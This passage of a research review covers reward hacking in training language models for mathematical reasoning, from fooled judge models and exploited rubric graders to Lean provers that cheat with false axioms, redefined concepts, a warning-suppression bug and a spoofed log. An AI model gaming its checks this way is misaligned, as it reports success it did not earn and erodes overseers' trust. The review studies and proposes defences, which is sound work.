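which is 0 if the judge is as reliable as before and 1 if it accepts everything. For the smaller model and the 7B Qwen judge, the share rose from 16% to 47%, so h is about 0.37. For the 3B Qwen judge it is 0.82. Across the twelve combinations, h was lower for judges that had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges did better within each family, but size alone is a poor guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, h was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

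Some researchers expect the speed of hacking to depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, so a judge would become less safe as the policy improves. Wang's two planned comparisons suggest otherwise. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the 7B judge had over the larger one, but wrong answers fooled it 3.5 times sooner. With only twelve combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of this lead from that of the judge's own ability.

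These experiments fall far short of testing a strong process check. The models were small and the problems easy. The judges were asked only whether the final answer was correct, and they had to answer yes or no without first writing any reasoning. A judge that checked each step might have noticed that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41.

One response to judge hacking is to change how the policy learns, leaving the judge alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the response would lose most of the score. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer only in one particular layout. If J is the expected reward, the method maximises

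J − γ‖∇J‖²

The second term penalises steep gradients and so steers training towards flatter regions, where a proxy reward should be more accurate. The method estimates the penalty's effect by nudging the model's parameters along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes. In one experiment on GSM8K, the true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and adding the penalty prevented the collapse. The judge had access to the correct answer, so it was checking answers, not reasoning.

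The researchers acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover regions that are flat but wrong. Some of the hacks above may exploit such regions. "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" and an empty response all scored well with the same PRM, so that trick didn't depend on one exact phrase.

Researchers can also harden the judge. Wang cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found short strings that flip a judge's verdict and showed that a hardened judge stopped rewarding them during training. Fluent wrong solutions are harder to catch, because the judge has to do the mathematics to recognise them.

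### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy won't necessarily exploit the worst. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first by multiplying two rates that they measured before training: how often the policy produces a pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying by the number of responses per training step gives what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per step:

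exposure = responses per step × rate of production × rate of acceptance

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1 rewarded examples per step. A pattern that the policy produces only 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The first pattern would be rewarded about four times as often, although someone looking only at the judge's acceptance rates would single out the second.

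The researchers tested this on 14 known types of meaningless response that some judges accept as correct. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced these responses by itself, so the researchers used fine-tuning to plant them at different rates. Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, the prediction was right every time. Blocking the pattern that had taken over helped little, because another replaced it after only 10 or 20 training steps.

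Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Honest attempts at these mostly failed, so rewards were rarer and GRPO gave each one a larger advantage, which meant a successful trick changed the policy much more. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems, and an accepted response got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8.

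The judges in this study compared the response with a reference answer, so they weren't process checks. Nobody has tested whether the prediction also works for flaws in reasoning. If it does, common flaws are the most dangerous, because the policy already produces them. But GRPO reinforces only responses that score above average. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted 30% of responses with the predicted pattern and 26% of responses overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never became common.

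A judge can thus miss some flaws without training the model to produce them. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 3% of the unsound solutions. If it missed every kind of flaw equally rarely, training against it should make each kind rarer. If it nearly always missed one kind, such as a neglected precondition, training could make that kind more common, even with an average miss rate of 3%.

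## How can training reward sound reasoning?

Several training methods have made models' reasoning sounder, as judged by human graders or by models that played no part in the training. One method scores each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Another rewards only correct answers but uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on. DeepSeekMath-V2 retrains the checker as the policy improves. Because a policy can learn to exploit its own checker, the most useful results come from graders that were not part of the reward, and these results are often more modest than the headline figures.

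### A marking scheme for each problem

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* introduces a rubric reward model, which marks a solution out of 10 against a scheme (a rubric) for the problem in question. Yuan and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each training problem. The prompt forbids vague criteria such as "rigor" and asks for actions that a marker can observe, such as "Correctly writes the distance formula".
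2. Gemini uses the rubrics to mark sample solutions, some by the small model the researchers wanted to improve and some by Gemini itself.
3. A second small model learns to reproduce Gemini's marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

In the last stage, the reward is

R = 1 − |predicted mark − Gemini's mark| / 10

so a prediction that is three marks out earns 0.7.

The prompt includes an example rubric for proving that four given points form a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for proving the necessary properties and 3 for concluding from them that the shape is a square. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. Other rubrics target flaws the researchers had catalogued, for example by requiring a check that x is not 0 before dividing by it. The researchers dropped the problems that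 Gemini got wrong, which left about 9,000 of 10,000 problems.

The rubric model had an F1 of 0.693 at detecting unsound solutions with correct answers, 0.312 higher than the PRM and 0.144 higher than Qwen3-4B prompted with a list of flaws. The comparison with Qwen3-4B doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because only the rubric model had trained on Gemini's marks. A policy can also earn the maximum reward without reasoning soundly, since 17.6% of the solutions with 10 out of 10 were unsound.

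The researchers tested the reward by training Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 200 steps, once on final answers and once on rubric marks alone. The table shows the results on AIME 2024. Gemini again judged the reasoning for the verified score.

| Training reward | Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 58% | 26.7% |
| Rubric mark | 84% | 62.6% |

The types of flaw changed too. These are the numbers of unsound solutions that Gemini found in four of the six categories:

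| Flaw | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for mistakes. In the problem about six rounds of reflections and shifts, for example, the rubric-trained model worked out that one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so two rounds return any point to its start, and so do six. When it checked its answer, it wrote that (−7, −1) goes to (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), but the argument is sound without the check.

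These counts exclude unsound solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, because the researchers reason that the reward could never have corrected them. But a policy that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly would produce such solutions, so the fall from 175 to 50 can't rule out that the policy learned to do this.

### Did Gemini mark its own work?

Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples that trained the rubric model, and judged the final results, so the policy might have learned to write in a way that Gemini approves of. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues had human annotators label correct answers from both trained models, with four attempts at each problem, and compared the labels with Gemini's verdicts.

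| | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric marks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to annotators | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound, according to annotators | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Unsound solutions that Gemini passed | 8 | 1 |
| Sound solutions that Gemini flagged | 41 (16%) | 52 (17%) |

Gemini passed more unsound solutions from the other model than from the rubric-trained one, and it wrongly flagged sound solutions from both at almost the same rate. Bias in Gemini's grading is therefore unlikely to explain the rubric-trained model's higher verified scores.

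The same human labels also show a smaller improvement than the AIME results suggest. Rubric training produced about a fifth more sound solutions, but the number of unsound ones stayed the same. The unsound share of correct answers fell by only about 4 percentage points, which could be chance. The results are compatible because Verified Pass@1024 measures whether at least one of 1,024 attempts is sound, while the human labels describe typical attempts. The human labels are therefore more relevant to someone who will read a single solution.

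The human check can't show whether the rubrics helped or whether any marks from Gemini would have worked as well. Testing that would require training on marks Gemini gave without a rubric. Yuan and colleagues considered this too expensive, at about 200 calls to Gemini per problem (10 solutions of 20 steps each), compared with one call to write a rubric. However, a judge that reads a whole solution at once would need only about 10 calls per problem. The one-call figure also excludes the marking of the training examples.

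In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a more independent test of rubric rewards in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong grader and had three other models review the grader's marks. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the model's newly credited criteria that all three reviewers rejected.

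| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The graders often gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, or for a claim that the response never stated. In mathematics, the second mistake would mean accepting a missing derivation. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred its responses from before training. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and less relevant, because the rubrics mostly rewarded including content.

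Researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

### Using step scores only to select solutions

A gentler method sets the reward from the answer key and uses the process check only to choose which solutions the policy learns from. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a solution this method should discard. In the problem, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The model first weighed the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those pans should hold 3 and 8 grams, so seeing one side sink gives little information about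 which coin is fake. The model still gave the correct minimum of two weighings.

Their method, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), works as follows:

1. The policy writes more solutions than it will train on, for example sixteen when it will train on eight.
2. The answer key sorts them into correct and wrong.
3. A PRM scores every step, and each solution gets its average step score, minus a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
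4. The method keeps eight solutions, with the numbers of correct and wrong ones as equal as possible. Among the correct solutions, it keeps those with the highest scores. Among the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores.
5. GRPO trains the policy on these eight, using only the answer reward.

For a solution with H steps scored r₁ to r_H, the selection score is

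c = (r₁ + … + r_H)/H − λ if H = 1 or H ≥ H_max, and (r₁ + … + r_H)/H otherwise

where λ is the size of the penalty and H_max the number of steps at which it starts to apply.

Suppose ten of the sixteen solutions are correct. The method keeps the four best correct solutions and four of the six wrong ones. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, each correct solution it keeps has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, whatever their step scores. The six discarded correct solutions have no effect on training, so any with flawed reasoning are neither reinforced nor penalised.

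PROF leaves less to exploit than adding the step scores to the reward. If all sixteen answers in a group are wrong and the step scores count towards the reward, the solution with the highest step scores gets a positive advantage, and the policy learns to write more like it. Under PROF, all the rewards in that group are equal, so every advantage is zero, and a "Thank you" that raises the PRM's score gains nothing without a correct answer.

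Training still pushes the model towards correct solutions that the PRM scores highly, although the penalty on the number of steps limits padding. On hard problems, the filter also has few correct solutions to choose from. If only three of the sixteen are correct, it keeps all three, even if all are unsound.

Ye and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives, training on answers alone and adding the average step score to the answer reward. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

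| Starting model | Answers only | Step scores added to reward | PROF, random wrong solutions | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward was worse than ignoring them in all three cases, and solutions again grew longer and more repetitive. Selecting solutions by step scores helped in five of six cases. The exception was the Llama model when wrong solutions were selected this way as well as correct ones, perhaps because the PRM had trained on Qwen-style text. Replacing the PRM with a weaker one a fifth of the size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 51.0% with selection, compared with 47.5% when the scores were part of the reward.

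Accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning became sounder, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no role in the training, look for flaws in correct solutions. It found them in 8% of solutions from the model trained on answers alone and 6% from the model trained with PROF. Claude had found flaws in 26% of a sample of correct solutions from the same model before training. If the samples are comparable, most of the improvement came with the answer reward alone. But Ding and colleagues, who used the same base model and a different checker, found that the share of correct solutions with flaws stayed at about 30% throughout training on answers alone.

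The filter itself is fairly coarse. When it discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions in that sample, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. Among the solutions that remained, the flawed share would be

0.263 × 0.341 / 0.5 ≈ 18%

compared with 26% before filtering. A modest effect on the reasoning is what one would expect from a filter that leaves this many flaws.

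In another test, the researchers had the model continue from intermediate steps of solutions with correct answers. It reached the correct answer 9 to 37 percentage points more often, depending on the benchmark, when the steps came from the PROF model's solutions. But this measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is sound.

### Checking the checker's objections

Neither method works without outside help on problems that ask for a proof, where there may be no answer to match and no stronger model to write the marking scheme. Shao and colleagues therefore trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to judge proofs as well as write them. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians give a sample of them marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. A model called the verifier then learned to write an analysis of a proof and predict its mark. If s is the expert's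 mark and s′ the verifier's, the reward for the mark is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has the same weakness as an outcome reward, because it depends on the score and not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that gives it 0.5 for a division by zero that isn't in the proof still earns the full reward of 1.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a second model that reads the verifier's analysis and assesses whether the reported flaws exist and justify the mark. Experts first graded a set of analyses for it to learn from. The verifier's reward then became

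R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the analysis. The imaginary division by zero should now earn 0, despite the correct mark.

After this training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier had also supplied the reward, so the increase shows only that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. An independent reader would have to check whether the verifier invented fewer flaws.

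Kong and colleagues used a similar reward, but with experts' analyses as the reference, to train the proof checker that outperformed GPT-5.5. Their results are better evidence that rewarding the analysis can produce a good checker, because experts also labelled the test proofs.

### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

The model that writes proofs, which Shao and colleagues call the generator, tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. They therefore made it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

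R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's mark for the proof, and R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment. R_Z is R_score × R_meta as before, but with the verifier's mark in place of the expert's. The table shows what the generator earns if it follows the layout and the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks. The meta-verifier is unlikely to give full marks if the self-assessment misses a flaw.

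| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's mark for the proof | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Writing a correct proof and recognising it earns the most. Failing and admitting it earns a little, while failing and claiming success earns nothing.

Bluffing can still pay if the verifier is poor. Suppose the generator knows that its proof is worthless, and the verifier has a probability p of mistakenly giving it full marks. Claiming success then earns p on average. Admitting failure earns 0.24 if the verifier notices and 0.76 if it doesn't, since the proof still gets full marks but the self-assessment is now "wrong". Claiming success is better if

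p > 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.5. The reward therefore favours honesty as long as the verifier catches such proofs more than half the time. It doesn't stop training from reinforcing the flawed proofs that get through, and the meta-verifier can't help with those, because it only examines flaws that somebody has reported.

### Retraining the checker

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a fixed verifier would miss more of them. Shao and colleagues therefore alternated between training the verifier and training the generator, using the generator's latest proofs as new examples for the verifier. At first, experts marked these proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. Later, the researchers automated the marking:

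1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis stands if most of the reviews confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest mark stand, the proof gets that mark.
4. If no reported flaw stands, the proof gets a mark of 1.
5. If the evidence is unclear, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

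This procedure relies on the observations that repeated attempts are more likely to find a real flaw and that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. It replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

The procedure is weakest when every analysis misses the same flaw, because the proof then gets a mark of 1 and the next verifier learns to accept the flaw. This is a realistic risk because the eight readings in Kong and colleagues' tests mostly agreed with one another, including in their errors. The obvious safeguard would be to have experts mark some proofs occasionally.

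### What the experts found

The strongest evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from competition problems. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the results to write improved versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
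|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The best human score in that Putnam competition was 90. The proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 checks, and where the model failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. If the model had merely learned to fool its verifier, the experts would have rejected proofs that passed those checks.

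These results cover only 24 problems, and the 2024 problems had been public for months before the model's release, so the model may have seen solutions to some of them. The results also reflect the whole system, including a very large search, and Shao and colleagues don't isolate how much meta-verification contributed to the final proofs. Their single-attempt comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence because it uses their own verifier as the judge.

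Other groups have since built on this approach. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) first trains a model on final answers and then uses DeepSeekMath-V2's verdict on the full solution as the reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes, checks and refines proofs in ordinary language. The system scored 30 of 42 points on the then-new IMO 2026 problems, enough for a gold medal.

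### A small model with borrowed graders

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with only 4 billion parameters could learn to write olympiad proofs. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning, in which GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, marked each proof out of 7 using a rubric that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for the problem.

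GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so a grader that is always one mark too strict does no harm. When choosing a grader, the researchers therefore subtracted each grader's average mark for a problem from its individual marks before comparing them with the reference marks. If one grader gives three solutions 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 3, 5 and 7, both sets of marks become −2, 0 and 2, so the difference is zero.

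On 438 solutions that people had marked out of seven, GPT-OSS-20B's marks differed from theirs by an average of 1.21 with a prompt that required strict use of the rubric, and by 1.43 with a more flexible prompt. On a second set, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference, a grader six times as large was only slightly more accurate, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.19. Showing the grader a reference proof made its marks slightly less accurate. The training still worked, even though an average error of more than one mark out of seven is considerable.

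| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After imitation and rubric rewards | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, for comparison | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs in the first two columns and had also written the training rubrics, so it wasn't a fully independent judge. The last column is better evidence because it depends only on final answers, and the rubric training used proof problems. The 10-point gain there can't come from tailoring proofs to a grader. On IMO-ProofBench, by contrast, imitation accounts for almost all of the improvement.

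An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting Gemini 3 Pro. The human and automatic marks agreed on most problems, though Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher ones. They differed greatly on only one problem, from IMO 2025, where the human evaluator rejected a long calculation because it contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking, since other models tried similar calculations. But a grader that doesn't check every line of a long calculation can still give an honest attempt too much credit.

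Insisting on rigour can also reduce accuracy. When QED-Nano used DeepSeek's procedure of repeatedly checking and rewriting solutions, its score on IMO-AnswerBench fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The procedure rejected correct answers with incomplete arguments and replaced them with answers that looked more rigorous but were sometimes wrong. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model.

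### Cost, outside help and updating

| | Rubric reward model | PROF | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main extra cost | Writing a rubric for each problem and marking sample solutions | Writing extra solutions and scoring their steps | Expert marking, then many analyses of each proof |
| Needs a stronger model | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, an existing PRM is enough | No, but needs experts to begin with |
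| Needs an answer key | To screen the problems, not for the reward | Yes | No |
| Updates the checker during training | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence from outside the reward | Human labels: unsound share of correct answers 33%, compared with 38% | Claude's review: 6% flawed, compared with 8% | Expert marks: 118 of 120 on Putnam 2024 |

PROF is the easiest method to adopt for problems with known answers. It uses more compute than ordinary GRPO for the same number of training steps, but Ye and colleagues report that it was still almost 2 percentage points more accurate when both used the same amount of compute. Its main advantage is that it limits the harm a bad PRM can do.

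Rubrics allow finer distinctions, since a nearly complete argument scores higher than a guess. But Yuan and colleagues' version has rubrics only for problems that the stronger model can already solve, so it is better suited to bringing a small model closer to a large one than to training the best models.

A fixed checker also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may undervalue valid arguments of a kind it wasn't trained on. A policy would learn to exploit the opposite error, where the checker gives full marks to a new kind of bad argument. PROF limits this risk by requiring a correct answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 can't rely on answers, so its verifier must keep improving, and retraining improves it only if the new labels identify flaws that the old verifier missed.

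## Does machine-checked proof remove the problem?

Machine-checked proof removes a large part of the problem, because a persuasive but invalid argument gets no credit. But models trained with it have still gotten credit for theorems they did not prove, by exploiting faults in the software around the checker or by changing what the theorem means. Even a valid proof is of little use if the formal statement differs from the original problem.

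### How a proof assistant works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer normally does it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, the claim that n² + n is always even looks like this:

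`theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n)`

The brackets introduce an arbitrary natural number n, and the claim about it follows the last colon. The definition of "even" comes from Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

Next, a person or a model writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands that Lean expands into a complete chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules and accepts the theorem only if all of them are valid. A proof by induction, for example, must show that the claim holds for 0 and that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n. The second part works because (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is larger than n² + n by 2(n + 1), which is even. A solution that only tries n = 1, 2 and 3 lacks this step, so the kernel rejects it.

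Lean's check doesn't depend on how a proof was found. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which uses a search program to settle questions in algebra, treats everything outside the check by Lean's kernel as untrusted. The search may miss a solution or produce a file that Lean rejects, but it can't make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a language model that writes proofs.

Machine-checked proof is the strictest process check available. The kernel checks inferences regardless of style, so it would not accept "similar contradictions arise" in place of an argument. Judges of natural-language proofs miss some flaws, but a kernel that works correctly catches every flaw in the proof of the formal statement. It also rejects many good arguments because it allows no gaps, even ones that any mathematician could fill at once. A rejection is therefore only weak evidence that the idea behind a proof was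 wrong.

### Faults in the software around the kernel

Lean lets users mark an unfinished part of a proof with the placeholder "sorry". Lean then treats the gap as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and normally prints a warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions before 4.20.0 that could suppress this warning. A command that searches for useful theorems could leave a gap and still report success. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek's model for writing Lean proofs, depended on the bug.

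Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, argue that graders should therefore audit proofs at the kernel level. The grader uses Lean to list the axioms the finished theorem depends on, instead of searching the text for a placeholder. They audited every compiled proof by three models on four benchmarks, using Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug. The table shows how many of the 659 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover appeared to solve, and how many of those solutions passed the audit.

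| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of the solutions. Going from 32 to 128 independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was only one. As with lucky final answers, more attempts give a model more chances to pass without solving the problem.

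Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The audit doesn't support a claim quite that strong, since it found no such proofs from the other two models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. The DeepSeek model's tricks also never worked on the other three benchmarks. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher number of false solutions under tree search to the search itself, because they reported only one run on PutnamBench.

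An audit needs a reliable source of information. The audit in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) originally read the list of axioms from the log that Lean produces while compiling a file. In a deliberate attack, a file wrote a false report into this log, and the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. A separate program now queries the dependencies directly. *AXLE* (2026), a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, allows only three standard axioms. But it assumes that the kernel has checked every theorem, so it doesn't protect against code that inserts an unchecked one. Slower tools protect against this by rechecking the whole proof from scratch.

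The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, and that Lean's developers dealt with several in August 2026. Lean now comes with four more kernels, so users can check the same proof with independent programs. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. A bug in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so there is also a version in another programming language.

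In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is close to a counterexample, but the bug it used was outside the kernel.

### Changing what the theorem means

Someone could redefine "even" to include every number and then prove that n² + n is even. The theorem would look the same, the proof would be valid, and the kernel would correctly accept it. An audit of the axioms would find nothing suspicious.

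The Chinese company Meituan encountered tricks of this kind while training a 560-billion-parameter prover (*LongCat-Flash-Prover*, 2026). The reward required the proof to compile and the target theorem to match the original. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, because legitimate proofs often need extra definitions and intermediate results. Around training step 80, the share of attempts that earned the reward jumped.

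The researchers found nine kinds of cheating. Some proofs introduced a false axiom, from which anything follows. Others redefined a concept or a number used in the problem, made Lean stop processing before it reached the theorem, or replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.

To stop this, the researchers wrote a program that breaks the original problem and the submitted proof into grammatical parts and looks for forbidden changes. They added this structural check to the reward, resumed training from step 80, and compared the two models on 1,024 training problems.

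| Requirements met | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compiles and matches the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old checks, the cheating model appeared to solve nearly everything, but 71% of its accepted proofs failed the structural check. Cheating also seems to have replaced genuine proofs, since the model trained on the repaired reward produced many more proofs that passed all three checks.

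The repair was incomplete, since 29% of the second model's proofs that met the old requirements still failed the structural check. The true success rate could also be lower than 48.7%, because this model was trained against the same check that produced the figure, and a proof that used a trick the check misses would count as a success. A more robust approach is to keep the original statement in a separate file that the model can't edit and compare the finished theorem with it.

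### When the formal statement is wrong

Most mathematical problems are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into Lean's formal language before Lean can check a proof. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can't detect a mistake in the translation.

Striking out the 6s in 26/64 gives the wrong answer, 2/4. But if the translator writes

`theorem strike_sixes : (26 : ℕ) / 64 = 2 / 4`

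the statement is trivially true. The symbol ℕ tells Lean to use natural numbers, for which division discards the remainder. Both sides are therefore 0. With fractions instead of natural numbers, the statement would be false and the kernel would accept no proof of it.

Lean has other conventions that can mislead someone translating a problem into it. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such hazards in 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings. Many of these may be harmless, and the versions overlap, but 398 came with a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample to the stated theorem.

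Some statements are true only because their assumptions contradict each other. In one problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, N had to be the smallest period of a sequence. The formal translation required that no natural number below N be a period, but those numbers included 0, and every sequence repeats after zero steps. No sequence could meet the condition, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

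Other translations make the problem easier by leaving something out, such as the question of when an inequality becomes an equality. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, solved Problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Mistakes in a statement can also make it unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. A benchmark score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether mistakes more often make problems easier or impossible.

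Translations therefore need their own check, which often means using a language model as judge again. The researchers tested two models on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was particularly bad at detecting formal statements that expressed a different claim from the original problem, with an F1 of 0.15. Such a judge can help a human reviewer decide where to look, but it can't replace the reviewer.

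Meituan's researchers used two language models to judge whether translations preserved the meaning. By this measure, LongCat-Flash-Prover produced an acceptable translation of at least 97% of the problems in each of seven benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem and access to checking tools. But the researchers had used the same kind of check to select its training examples, and one mistaken acceptance in eight attempts is enough for a failure to count as a success. A model rewarded for both translating and proving could learn to write easy-to-prove statements that pass the check without preserving the problem's meaning.

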